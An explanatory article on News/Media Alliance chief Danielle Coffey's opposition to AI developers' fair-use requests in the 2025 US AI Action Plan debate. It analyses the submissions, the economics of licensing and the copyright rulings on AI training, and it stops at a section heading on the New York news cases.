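# Danielle Coffey's opposition to a fair-use exemption in the US AI Action Plan debate

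## What did OpenAI, Google and others ask the White House for?

In March 2025, several of the largest American AI developers asked the Trump administration to protect their use of copyrighted works to build AI models. The White House was then collecting ideas for its AI Action Plan, which it published that July. The developers argued that this use was already lawful under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without permission or payment. Danielle Coffey, head of a trade association of news and magazine publishers, answered that existing copyright law should stand and that developers should license what they use. Commentators came to describe the dispute as one over a "fair-use exemption", a phrase that covers several different requests.

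Coffey became president and chief executive of the News/Media Alliance ("the Alliance") on 1 June 2023. She had joined in 2015 as its general counsel and ran its advocacy. Her official Alliance biography, *Danielle Coffey*, puts the membership at 2,000 news and magazine outlets. These outlets have a direct interest in the outcome because they own articles that developers copy. Developers have no legal reason to pay for that copying unless it requires permission, which publishers could then sell.

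### Fair use, training and retrieval

Copyright gives an owner the exclusive right to reproduce a work. Fair use, the main limit on that right here, began with judges, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act in 1976. The text, in the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, gives courts four factors to weigh:

- the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial (courts also ask whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a further purpose or has a different character from the original);
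- the nature of the work;
- how much of the work the copier took;
- market harm, the effect of the copying on the market for the work or on its value.

Courts weigh the fair-use factors on the facts of each case. The House committee behind the 1976 Copyright Act thought no general definition of fair use was possible and wanted courts to be free to adapt the doctrine.

Fair use is also a defense, so the party that copied has to prove it. Developers need the defense because they copy works. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) describes how they make copies at each step as they download, convert, filter and store works.

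Training means adjusting a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The numbers start random. The developer repeatedly runs the model on examples, measures its errors, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce them. The finished model is a set of numbers rather than a store of articles, although models memorize some passages and can reproduce them.

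Retrieval-augmented generation happens after training, when someone asks a question. The system fetches current documents and gives them to the model along with the question. The U.S. Copyright Office gives the example of a user who asks which show won the drama award at the 2024 Emmys: the assistant writes search queries, pulls the full text of articles from CBS, Billboard and others, and composes its answer from them. This also involves copying, which the Office noted is a particular concern for news organizations. Unlike a model that relies only on last year's articles, a retrieval system can summarize this morning's article for someone who might otherwise have visited the publisher's site. The copyright passages that OpenAI, Google and their coalition sent to the White House concern training, and none mentions retrieval.

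### The consultation

On 23 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for a plan within 180 days to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. On 6 February the government published the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), issued on behalf of the White House science office. Anyone could submit a response of up to 15 pages until 15 March. The request contained no question about fair use. It mentioned intellectual property once, in a long list of possible topics that included chips and export controls, so respondents who wrote about training on copyrighted works raised the subject themselves.

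Mintz's *Trump Administration Receives 8,755 Comments for AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm bulletin of 21 March, gives the early count in its title. NITRD's official page, *Comments Received in Response to* the request, now holds 10,068 responses, excluding duplicates and irrelevant submissions. In March the government had not yet released any of them. Reporters worked from the comments that submitters chose to publish, which helps explain why two companies came to represent the whole industry.

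### What the developers wrote

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, signed the company's submission of 13 March. About a page and a half of its fifteen pages cover copyright, under the title "Promoting the Freedom to Learn". The phrase refers to both Americans' freedom to learn from AI and AI models' ability to learn from copyrighted material, but omits a legal difference between them. Copyright does not cover reading a newspaper, which involves no copying, but a developer who trains a model on the newspaper does make copies, and whether those copies need permission is in dispute.

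OpenAI's legal argument was that its models extract patterns, linguistic structures and contextual insights from works and do not replicate them for the public. It said training therefore makes something new "without eroding the commercial value of those existing works", but gave no figures to support this claim about market harm. A model trained not to replicate works may also still do so. The U.S. Copyright Office cites research in which one model had memorized at least one percent of a training set of more than 200 million documents, and notes that models have given users near-exact text from news stories.

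OpenAI's other argument was that American companies needed fair use to compete with China. It said the release of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, showed that the American lead was narrow. It also said Chinese developers would have unfettered access to data, including copyrighted data, regardless of other countries' laws. If American companies are "left without fair use access," OpenAI argued, "the race for AI is effectively over."

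The argument depends on that last step, which holds only if the data American companies could license or use freely fell so far short of their needs that they would lose the lead. Lehane offered no estimate of the shortfall. The copyright section does not mention licensing, which leaves fair use and no access as the only options. The argument is also more about policy than law. None of the four fair-use factors mentions foreign competition, although the list is not exhaustive.

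OpenAI warned as well against the European Union's text-and-data-mining exception. Such an exception is a statutory permission to copy works for computational analysis, and the European version lets owners opt out by reserving their rights. OpenAI objected that this made the supply of data unpredictable, especially for small firms. It then asked the government for four things:

- to shape international discussions on copyright and keep other countries from imposing their rules on American firms;
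- to assess how much data American developers can get, and whether other countries restrict it;
- to open up more government-held data;
- to monitor domestic debates and lawsuits, "weighing in where fundamental, pro-innovation principles are at risk".

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology Policy's Request for Information* (2025), filed on the same day, gives copyright one paragraph in twelve pages, under a heading about access to data for "fair learning". Google says "balanced" rules, "such as fair use and text-and-data mining exceptions", have been critical to AI. It says they allow training on publicly available copyrighted material "without significantly impacting rightsholders" and spare developers "often highly unpredictable, imbalanced, and lengthy negotiations with data holders".

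Google wants to avoid negotiating with copyright owners. Bargaining with millions of them would be slow, and for many obscure works it might cost more than the work is worth. But publishers want to negotiate, and large news publishers are well known and easy to find. Google's only example was scientific papers, and it gave no evidence for its claim about the effect on owners.

In its summary, Google recommended federal policies that "preserve access to data for fair learning", which was the closest it came to a request on copyright. Its paragraph on copyright praises balanced laws but doesn't say what the administration should do. By contrast, Google asked for a federal privacy framework and continued access to a patent review procedure.

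AI Progress (2025), a coalition of Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Midjourney, Microsoft and OpenAI, was more direct in the comment it filed on 14 March. It asked policymakers to preserve the flexibility of copyright law and to "affirm that it is a protected fair use to train on publicly available works". It relied on cases in which courts had excused copying that served a new technology, including Google's scanning of millions of books to build a search function. The analogy is strongest where the new product does not compete with the works copied, and the coalition itself described fair use as covering copying that "does not function as a market substitute". Its comment did not examine the evidence on whether AI products compete with news.

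The coalition opposed a statutory license, under which the law would permit training in return for a set payment, because the license's administrators would have to pay royalties on billions of works, some of them anonymous or unclaimed. It also opposed any duty to disclose training data.

### Affirm, codify or create

Three requests sit behind the word "exemption", and they would leave publishers in different positions.

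The mildest option is to affirm that current law already allows training. A publisher could still sue and try to prove market harm. Congress would go further if it codified that view by writing into the statute that training is fair use. Good evidence of lost sales would then be of little help to a publisher. A new exception would permit training without regard to the four fair-use factors. It could be worse for copyright owners than fair use, or better if it came with conditions such as the European opt-out.

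| Submission | Wording that fits affirming | Wording that leans toward codifying | Wording that leans toward a new exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Lehane) | "preserving" models' ability to learn; "longstanding copyright principles" | the complaint that the US does not "clearly protect AI training by statute" | none |
| Google | "preserve access to data" | none | "text-and-data mining exceptions" |
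| AI Progress | "affirm that it is a protected fair use" | training must be fair use "as a matter of law" | none |

Most of the wording fits the first reading. The main exception is OpenAI's complaint about the missing statute, which appears in a list of China's advantages, well away from the four requests. OpenAI did want legislation to override state AI laws, and it noted in a footnote to that proposal that this would take an act of Congress, but the copyright section has no such note.

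Google's reference to text-and-data-mining exceptions probably describes the law in other countries rather than a request for a new law in the United States, which has no such exception. In *Copyright and the AI Action Plan*, the law professor Matthew Sag (2025) explains that the United States and Israel rely on fair use for this kind of copying, while Japan, Singapore and the European Union have express exceptions. Google (2025) also mentioned fair use alongside such exceptions when it answered a British consultation that February, giving Japan and Singapore as examples of the latter. Complete Music Update (2026) reported that a 2026 Google white paper again discussed fair use in the United States and exceptions elsewhere.

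The phrase "as a matter of law," used by the coalition that included OpenAI and Google, is harder to classify. Read literally, it would make all AI training fair use, whatever the evidence in a given case. If Congress or the courts adopted that position, the result would be close to what critics mean by an exemption.

Others in the consultation wanted fair use for AI training written into law. The Authors Alliance (2025), a group for authors who favor wide access to their work (and unrelated to Coffey's association), recommended "legislative action explicitly recognizing AI training as fair use". In a separate comment, Sag asked only that the plan "explicitly affirm" the importance of fair use and similar exceptions.

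Press reports seldom distinguished between these three. One article was headlined *Google joins OpenAI in pushing feds to codify AI training as fair use*. SiliconANGLE (2025) listed Google's paragraph among the company's suggestions on "legislative matters". The Verge (2025) wrote that the two companies were pushing the government to allow training on copyrighted material, which could mean any of the three.

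The word "exemption" does not appear in OpenAI's copyright section or the coalition's comment, and Google used it only when discussing privacy law. Mintz wrote of "fair use exemptions" when summarizing the technology companies' position and "the fair use exemption" when summarizing that of the Hollywood figures who opposed them, though its quotation from the Hollywood group refers instead to weakening or eliminating copyright protections. The term was therefore at least partly a neutral summarizer's shorthand and not only a critic's label. It is imprecise, because Congress has long treated fair use and an exemption as different things. In 1976, the House committee endorsed fair use and, in the same report, rejected "a specific exemption" for educational copying.

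### What a president can do

The White House could grant only the first request by itself. A president can state a position on what copyright law means, propose legislation, and have government lawyers argue the point in court. Congress would have to amend the statute to codify a view of fair use or create an exception, and it is up to the courts to decide whether a particular developer's copying was fair.

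The administration later used all of these powers. In March 2026 it declared its view that training is fair use, left the legal question to the courts and made recommendations to Congress, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Trump's copyright deal* (2026), a post on an AI copyright blog. Mondaq's legal commentary *White House Publishes National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* noted that such a declaration lacks the force of law or precedent. In September 2026 the Department of Justice (2026) filed a brief in the New York lawsuits against OpenAI, under a statute that lets it "attend to the interests of the United States" in pending cases without the court's permission. OpenAI had requested this kind of "weighing in" eighteen months earlier.

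Judges may give weight to such a brief, but they do not have to follow it. In *Google v. Oracle*, a dispute over copied software code, the government filed a brief supporting Oracle, but the Supreme Court held in 2021 that Google's copying was fair use.

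## What did Coffey and the Alliance answer?

The News/Media Alliance submitted its ten-page comment, *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), on 14 March 2025, the day after OpenAI and Google submitted theirs. The comment names both companies as buyers of licenses and quotes OpenAI staff. It responds to the companies' position but does not mention what either had just sent to the White House.

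Coffey was more direct in a statement to Axios, saying that OpenAI's submission "would undermine the American economy" (*AI firms push to use copyrighted content freely*, 2025). She added that looser standards might be convenient for OpenAI in the short run but would be bad for everyone in the long run. She appears not to have addressed Google's submission by name in any interview or statement. In her formal statement in the Alliance's press release, she named no company. She said that intellectual property rights "encourage American innovation, rather than hinder it", and that the country could lead in both AI and content "rather than sacrificing one to benefit the other".

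### Existing law and the courts

The Alliance argued that copyright law "does not require revision" because it had already handled the photocopier, the VCR, the internet and streaming, and because fair use lets judges examine each new technology on its facts. It therefore considered new questions about AI "best left to the courts".

The Alliance could cite a February 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defense from Ross Intelligence, a startup that had trained a legal research tool on Thomson Reuters material. According to CJR's *The Battle over AI and Copyright Enters a New Phase* (2025), the judge rejected the defense because Ross's outputs competed directly with that material. The Alliance's description of the case as one about "directly competitive products" is fair, but it also limits the ruling's reach, since a general chatbot does not compete as plainly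 with every work in its training data.

A footnote in the filing quoted the developers' 2023 comments to the U.S. Copyright Office against them. OpenAI had called existing law "a sound foundation on which the courts can build", and Meta had credited America's lead in AI to its "principled approach to copyright law". These quotations count against calls for a new statute, but they do little to weaken a request that the government affirm current law, because the developers believe that current law already permits training. Both sides were content to let the courts decide, though they expected different rulings.

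Both the Authors Alliance and Coffey's association worried about how long the courts would take. The Alliance, which expects developers to win, counted more than 35 lawsuits by March 2025 and warned that waiting for the outcome could slow AI development for years. Coffey's association feared that publishers might meanwhile suffer damage that no later judgment could undo. At that point in its filing, it asked only that the plan "encourage AI developers to engage more collaboratively with content industries".

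On the next page the Alliance went much further, writing that the plan should "require those wishing to use protected content to negotiate and pay for it". An article is still protected by copyright when someone makes fair use of it, and nobody owes payment for a fair use. Read literally, then, the sentence would have the White House settle in publishers' favor a question that the Alliance had said the courts should decide. The developers' coalition asked for the opposite, saying that training must be fair use "as a matter of law".

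The "negotiate and pay" sentence closes a passage about foreign law, so it may mean only that developers should pay where the law already requires permission. The only requests about payment in the filing's conclusion are for respect for existing law and support for voluntary licensing, and the press release omits the "negotiate and pay" line. But the Alliance made much the same demand in advertisements a month later, which makes it less likely that the line was just loose drafting.

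### Subsidy and licensing

The Alliance said publishers should not have to "subsidize" AI any more than cloud companies should have to give away computing power. The comparison works for investment, since reporting and data centers both cost money. It works less well for use, because nobody else can use a chip while it is training one developer's model, whereas a copied article is still available to its readers. Copyright exists largely because copying is cheap and authors need some way to recover their costs, but fair use allows some copying for free. Calling unpaid training a subsidy assumes that it falls outside fair use, which is the point in dispute.

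The Alliance also argued on practical grounds that developers need a continuing supply of good journalism. It quoted OpenAI's Josh Tobin as saying that data quality is probably the biggest factor in a model's quality. It also cited research on "model collapse", a decline in quality that can occur when developers train models on the output of other models. This is a good reason for developers to want publishers to survive. But OpenAI's case for fair use started from the same premise, that good data matters so much that losing access to it would hurt. The two sides disagree over whether developers can get the data by paying for it.

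On this point, the Alliance had more than 100 publicly reported licensing deals as evidence. The buyers ranged from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI to small firms such as ProRata. The sellers included News Corp, Condé Nast and the Texas Tribune, as well as Lionsgate, Getty Images and Universal Music Group. So developers can also license content, although OpenAI had presented fair use and no access as the only options.

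The deals don't show that a developer could license everything it trains on, because these sellers are easy to find and many other owners are not. The total also combines licenses for training with licenses for "grounding", the filing's term for retrieval-augmented generation. A developer that pays to use current news in its answers has not conceded that it must pay to train.

The deals also matter in court because a judge can consider lost license fees under the market-harm factor. The Alliance pointed out that the Delaware judge had recognized a market for AI training data. Its citation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was weaker. It claimed he had "recently" said that creators deserve control over how others use their work, but he said this at a Senate hearing in 2023, nearly two years earlier.

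### China and the $2.09 trillion

OpenAI had warned that China would win the AI race if American developers lost fair use. The Alliance replied that strong intellectual property law had helped America lead in both media and technology, while "notoriously lax" protection had left countries such as China with fragile economies. It argued that American developers were citing Chinese infringement as a reason to give up that advantage. The Alliance repeated this argument to the White House in October 2025.

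The Alliance added that AI companies need legal protection too, citing DeepSeek, which OpenAI suspects of building its models from the outputs of OpenAI's products. The example is a poor fit because the Alliance itself called the suspected conduct an apparent violation of OpenAI's terms of service, which is a matter of contract, not copyright.

The reply also concerns the long run, whereas OpenAI was worried about the next few years. The Alliance rejected the idea that American AI "cannot compete without violating our laws", but, like OpenAI, it didn't estimate how good a model developers could build from licensed and freely available material. The Alliance assumed that unlicensed training is illegal when it wrote "violating our laws", though in the next paragraph it left that question to the courts.

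The Axios reporter raised a sharper objection, that the China argument would also justify mass surveillance. Chinese companies also get more sensor data because the state watches its citizens so closely, and few Americans would accept such surveillance in order to keep up. (Axios disclosed that it has a licensing and technology agreement with OpenAI.) Competition with China therefore cannot settle the matter alone, though the objection leaves open how much a licensing requirement would cost American developers.

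To show what the country stood to lose, the Alliance said that the "core copyright industries" contribute $2.09 trillion to the economy, almost eight percent of the total, and employ 11.6 million people. The figures come from *Copyright Industries in the U.S. Economy* (Dutra and Stoner, 2025), a report written for a coalition of copyright trade associations. Its definition of the core includes newspapers, books, film, music, broadcasting and "software in all formats, including video games". Microsoft, which belonged to the coalition asking for fair use, therefore presumably counts toward the total.

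Dutra and Stoner do not break the $2.09 trillion down by industry, so readers cannot subtract software from it. They report that in 2022 about $1.32 trillion of the core's $1.96 trillion, or two-thirds, was in what the government defines as the digital economy, a category wider than software. A different report, which Insurance Journal (2025) summarized, lists computer systems design and software publishing among the top employers in the copyright industries. The $2.09 trillion therefore includes a sizable part of the technology sector and is a poor measure of what news publishers have at stake. It is easy to misread because the Alliance introduced it directly after describing most rightsholders as individuals and small or medium-sized businesses.

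### Opt-outs abroad

The Alliance asked the administration to "push back" on text-and-data-mining exceptions with an opt-out, which the European Union had adopted and Britain was considering. Under such an exception, an owner who does nothing loses the right to refuse. The Alliance said opt-outs fail in practice because developers do not respect the technical signals that owners use to reserve their rights, and a small publisher cannot monitor every crawler or keep up with changing standards.

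OpenAI disliked the European opt-out too, because copyright owners could use it to withdraw data unpredictably. Both complaints could be true if large publishers can reserve their rights effectively and small ones can't. The Alliance gave no figures on how often developers ignore reservations. The only source it cited on the foreign rules was a submission by the Digital Creators' Coalition, another group of rightsholders.

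The Alliance says American law works the other way round. When Australia was weighing an exception in 2025, the Alliance described US copyright law as "fundamentally based on an opt-in framework", according to MediaPost's *News/Media Alliance Opposes Text, Data-Mining Exception For Australian Tech Firms*. This is right about the starting point but leaves out fair use, which allows copying even if the owner objects. An American publisher that loses a fair-use case has less control than a European one whose reservation the developer honors.

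### Disclosure and market power

The Alliance wrote that many of the bots that collect web pages conceal who runs them and why. A publisher cannot sell a license to a buyer it can't identify. The Alliance wanted developers to disclose enough for owners to learn when their work had gone into AI systems and how much of it was used. It accepted exclusions from disclosure for trade secrets and licensed material.

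This is the Alliance's strongest argument, and it supports the first one. An owner who does not know that a developer copied an article can't bring the lawsuit that is supposed to settle whether the copying was fair. The argument is also consistent with the claim that copyright law needs no revision, because a disclosure duty could exist alongside that law, and the filing explicitly left room for "legislative transparency measures".

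Part of the idea has since become a bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which Representatives Laurel Lee, a Republican, and Valerie Foushee, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would make crawlers identify themselves and state their purpose, and the Federal Trade Commission could seek civil penalties, according to Ripon Advance's *Lee's bipartisan bill would create transparency standards to help thwart stealth bots* (2026). The Alliance brought more than 300 publishers to Washington that autumn to lobby for it, according to Abu-Fadel's *More than 300 publishers press Congress on stealth bot bill* (2026). A Senate version followed on 18 November with the support of 131 organizations, the Alliance announced in *Over 130 News, Content, and Tech Organizations Back AI Bot Transparency Bill* (2026). As its sponsors describe it, the bill covers crawlers and not training sets, so publishers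 would learn who was visiting their sites but not which articles a developer had already used.

The Alliance's remaining argument in the filing was that dominant companies use their market power to tie search to generative AI, so publishers cannot refuse to let AI use their work without risking their visibility in search. Coffey had made a related complaint to the Senate in *Questions for the Record* (2024), accusing Google of keeping readers in a "walled garden" with ever more detailed snippets of other people's articles. For examples, the filing cited the Alliance's September 2022 white paper on Google, which predates ChatGPT's release.

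Better evidence came in September 2025, when the American judge ruling on remedies in the Google search case described publishers as "caught between a rock and a hard place", according to PPC Land's *Google emphasizes AI competition after court rejects Chrome breakup demands*, but ordered no change. Publishers could keep their work out of the training of Google's foundation models, but the same control did not cover AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in search results. So the Alliance was largely right about search and less so about training. A court could hold that training is fair use and still find that Google had abused its position in search.

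In that case the News/Media Alliance (2025) had asked for a way to "selectively opt out" of Google's AI search results. The Alliance opposes opt-outs, but an order that binds one named company is much easier to police than a signal addressed to every crawler on the web. Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, has since imposed such an order. Under its *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must give publishers effective controls over the use of their search content in generative AI.

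### The April 2025 campaign

The Alliance began a public campaign three weeks after the filing, asking members to run "Support Responsible AI" advertisements from 7 to 13 April. Its campaign page, *Ads* (2025), stated that "Big Tech is stealing the creative work of others", whereas in March the Alliance had said that the legality of such copying was a matter for litigation. TechSpot listed The New York Times, The Guardian and The Atlantic among the participants and quoted slogans such as "AI Steals from You Too".

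The campaign had three demands, which the Alliance set out in *News Media Publishers Run Coordinated Ad Campaign Urging Washington to Protect Content*:

- require technology and AI companies to compensate creators fairly;
- mandate transparency, sourcing and attribution in AI-generated content;
- prevent monopolies from coercive and anti-competitive practices.

Coffey said that publishers' investment "relies upon centuries-old IP protections" and that AI companies were using publishers' content to draw advertising and subscription revenue away from them. She also said that the industry "is not anti-AI".

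TechSpot took the first demand, for compensation, as a call for legislation. In its announcement, the Alliance called only on "Washington", but Washington probably could not require payment without a new law, since copyright owners generally enforce their rights by suing. The demands on transparency and monopolies fit the March filing, in which the Alliance called copyright law sufficient and asked for help in both areas. The demand for compensation does not fit, unless it means payment only where a court finds that the copying was not fair use, which existing law already provides for.

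The Alliance also would not accept every law that made developers pay. In October 2026, it led 63 signatories, according to Editor and Publisher's *Dozens of international media organizations back Australian creatives*, in urging Australia's prime minister to reject reported plans to shield developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or struck a set number of deals. The News/Media Alliance (2026) and its co-signatories objected that owners would lose control of their work and get less for it than they could negotiate themselves. The following month, an Australian parliamentary inquiry nonetheless backed finding a new way to compensate artists, Cedar News reported in *Labor wins Coalition support for AI copyright change despite backlash* (2026).

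## Would an exemption harm publishers?

In both Australia and Washington, the Alliance has insisted that publishers negotiate their own terms. Coffey argued that how much they can charge depends partly on what happens to a developer that refuses to pay. She said this in *Generative AI is an Existential Threat to Journalism*, an interview with DW Akademie, the media-development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. The interview is undated but probably took place in 2025 or later, because she mentions collective licensing, which the Alliance had only recently begun to offer in May 2025.

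Coffey said that developers are unsure whether the law requires them to pay, and that this uncertainty already keeps license prices below fair market value. If unlicensed copying were fair use, she said, the market "would vanish" and publishers would never get paid. This would also harm AI tools because they depend on good journalism, as the Alliance said in its filing.

Coffey was talking about a court ruling, which covers one developer's copying on one set of evidence. An exemption would go further by covering every developer at once.

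### How legal risk sets the price

To test the claim about prices, suppose a developer can copy a publisher's articles without permission, but doing so will cost it $10 million if a court finds it liable. A license removes that risk and provides $1 million worth of access that the developer could not otherwise get, such as to an archive that was never online. The most the developer will pay for the license is $10 million times the chance of liability, plus the $1 million.

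| Legal position | Expected liability avoided | Value of access | Most the developer will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability is certain | $10 million | $1 million | $11 million |
| Even odds | $5 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Exemption | none | $1 million | $1 million |

These are maximum prices, and bargaining would usually produce a lower one. The example also leaves out legal fees and any dislike of risk, both of which would make a developer willing to pay more.

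Coffey is right that uncertainty lowers prices, here from $11 million to $6 million. But uncertainty also keeps them well above the $1 million that a developer would pay under an exemption. She treats the price that a developer would pay if it were sure to be liable as the fair one, which assumes that publishers are right about the law.

Her word "vanish" fits some publishers better than others. Under an exemption, a newspaper with a paywall, a large archive or a live feed would still have something to sell, because the right to copy an article would not oblige the newspaper to supply it. A local news site that publishes its articles for free and relies on advertising has little access to sell, so the price it can charge could fall close to zero. An exemption might therefore lead more publishers to put their work behind paywalls, leaving readers with less free news.

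### What publishers earn from licenses

Most AI licensing deals are confidential, and the known figures come mainly from press reports about very large publishers. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024 that OpenAI's deal with News Corp, the Journal's owner, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, including credits for OpenAI's products. In 2025 it reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, a little under one percent of the Times's revenue. Neither figure separates payment for training from payment for other uses, and we can infer almost nothing from them about small publishers. The Alliance is trying to bring its smaller members into the market through a collective license.

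Given these sums, it is hard to argue that lost training fees alone would lead to less journalism. A newspaper that lost one percent of its revenue would probably not cut much reporting. Coffey could fairly reply that today's prices are depressed and that publishers would earn more if their rights were secure. Developers also face a free-rider problem. Each benefits if newspapers survive but would prefer that its competitors paid for them, so voluntary payments are unlikely to replace a legal duty to pay.

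### Retrieval and lost readers

The larger threat to newsrooms is the loss of readers, and on this point Coffey objects mostly to retrieval-augmented generation. She said that retrieval systems use "today's articles and breaking news" and serve the result to the same audience, which leaves publishers with no business model.

An exemption limited to training, the only use the developers had raised with the White House, would still let publishers sue over retrieval, and much of the harm Coffey described would not result. An exemption worded to cover "AI" in general, however, could protect both uses. Publishers would also lose leverage in deals that combine the two, because training would no longer carry any legal risk.

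With or without an exemption, copyright protects a reporter's wording but lets anyone use the facts. Experts interviewed for Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* said publishers suing over training must show that chatbots use their prose, or that AI is diluting the market for human-made journalism. A chatbot that retells a scoop in new words may draw readers away from the publisher without the answer itself infringing copyright, although the copying done to produce it could still be unlawful.

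### Does a lost fee count as harm?

Coffey's legal argument has a circularity problem. She said existing licenses help publishers in court because they show there is a market to harm. But a publisher loses a fee only if it had a right to charge one, and the court is trying to decide whether it had that right. If every lost fee counted, the owner would win on market harm in every case, since any copier could have paid something.

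The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, has ruled on when lost licensing fees count as harm. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), which concerned a company photocopying journal articles for its scientists, it counted lost fees only in markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), which concerned concert posters reprinted in a history of the Grateful Dead, it held that copyright owners cannot claim the market for transformative uses, even if some users have paid. The existence of licensing deals therefore doesn't settle whether lost AI training fees count. They do if training resembles Texaco's photocopying, and probably don't if a court finds it transformative.

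Coffey said that AI companies' use of news "clearly" serves the same purpose as the original. The claim is easier to defend for a chatbot summarizing this morning's news than for a model learning grammar and facts from forty years of articles.

The law professor Matthew Sag makes the circularity point in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), filed in the New York litigation against OpenAI. The brief formally supports neither side, though most of its argument favors the developers. Sag argues that copying does not replace the original if it does not communicate the author's original expression to a new audience, and that such copying is fair use unless it causes significant market harm of another kind. He bases this on two decades of rulings on machines that copy works to analyze them, including Google's book search and a plagiarism detector that stored student essays.

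Sag also argues that licenses bought for access, or to avoid litigation, do not establish a broader market for training. In the example above, those two motives account for the whole $6 million. This is a serious challenge to using the deals as evidence, but it may apply equally to any copyright license, since every license is in part a promise not to sue. The argument therefore works only if training is already fair use for other reasons.

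Sag is blunter about transaction costs, calling licensing at internet scale "impossible". He is probably right about the web as a whole, but large news publishers are easy to find, and a collective license lets a developer reach many small ones through one negotiation. Courts decide fair use case by case, so a judge could accept Sag's point for anonymous forum posts and reject it for the *Times*.

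Sag concedes that market harm may, in suitable cases, include indirect substitution for an author's expression, and that it may matter whether the developer had lawful access to the copies it used. A newspaper could use the second point if a crawler had bypassed its paywall.

The Authors Alliance also filed a brief, supporting OpenAI and Microsoft, a reminder that not every copyright owner gains from a licensing requirement.

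### *Ross* and the value of training data

The publishers' best precedent is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, the Delaware case that the Alliance cited to the White House. Ross built a legal search engine using about 25,000 memos. The memos' writers drew questions from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points on Thomson Reuters's Westlaw service. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes.

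Bibas counted lost fees as harm. He found harm both to Thomson Reuters's research business and to its ability to sell training data, according to *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), a summary by the law firm Skadden. Ross had to show that a market for training data was unlikely, and it did not produce enough evidence. Sag's *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)* (2025) criticizes the ruling, in which Bibas wrote that the effect on a potential market for training data "is enough".

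The Third Circuit, the appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the decision on 29 September 2026. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on whether AI training was fair use. It agreed that the market for licensing headnotes as training text was "rapidly developing" (quoted in Mills, 2026, *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*), and it did not require Thomson Reuters to show that it had already sold licenses to others. News publishers can show that they have sold licenses, so their evidence on this point is stronger.

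Mills goes too far in concluding that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" about an aspiring direct competitor. Ross had advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Ross's system returned passages from judges' opinions and generated no text of its own. ChatGPT generates text and has far more uses, so a court could find its purpose more transformative.

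In the Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen also argued that the judges had misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. News stories can usually be worded in more ways than a one-sentence statement of law, so this objection weakens publishers' position less than the differences between Ross and a chatbot do.

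### The Copyright Office's middle position

The U.S. Copyright Office took a more conditional view in a pre-publication report released in May 2025. It said lost licensing opportunities would count against fair use where licensing options exist or are likely to be feasible, but that there is no working market to harm where the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. This is a sensible answer to the transaction-cost objection, because it lets courts treat news differently from material that nobody could realistically license. It is a weaker answer to the circularity objection, because the owner may have no right to control a market even if licensing is feasible.

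The News/Media Alliance commended the Office, and Coffey said the report confirmed that copyright law could handle new technology. But she "would have preferred" a stronger conclusion on training with news. The Office had been firmer about retrieval, which it considered less likely to be transformative when a system summarizes news articles instead of linking to them. The Alliance, which prefers voluntary licensing, also called government intervention in licensing markets premature.

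The report does not bind courts. The White House fired the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, the day after the report's release, though MediaPost's *The AI Copyright Dodge* noted at the time that any connection was unclear. In June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to suspend an order keeping her in office while she contests the dismissal. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* explained that the Office might therefore still formally publish a final version.

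### Two defeats on lost fees in California

The two rulings closest to the news cases went against Coffey's argument. Federal judges in California issued them in June 2025, in cases about using books to train large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. Even assuming a market for training licenses could develop, he held, the Copyright Act did not entitle authors to it. He also ruled that Anthropic had no fair-use defense for building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Mills reported that the settlement received final approval in July 2026 and required the company to destroy the pirated files.

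Coffey said in a statement from the News/Media Alliance that the settlement reflected "a growing recognition that content creators must be compensated" when AI companies use their works. That interpretation is generous to her side, because Anthropic paid to end claims about pirated copies after it had won on training. Alsup had also accepted Anthropic's scanning of print books it had bought, so under his reasoning a developer may owe the price of a copy and nothing for training. For a publisher, this resembles the bottom row of the table, where only access keeps its value.

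In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also refused to count lost training fees, saying that counting them would be circular. He ruled for Meta because the thirteen authors had offered too little evidence of other harm. But he thought market dilution could often defeat fair use, since a model trained on human writing might produce so much competing text that it reduced sales of the originals. Alsup had dismissed the same worry, comparing it to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well. Sag calls such harms speculative and collective, and a poor fit for a system of individual rights.

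For news publishers, a claim of market dilution avoids the circularity problem because it concerns lost sales to readers and subscribers rather than lost licensing fees. Publishers would need evidence that AI-written text, and not search changes or social media, took those readers. Evidence that a retrieval system drew readers away from this morning's article would not by itself show that training on last year's articles did.

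### The news publishers' case in New York

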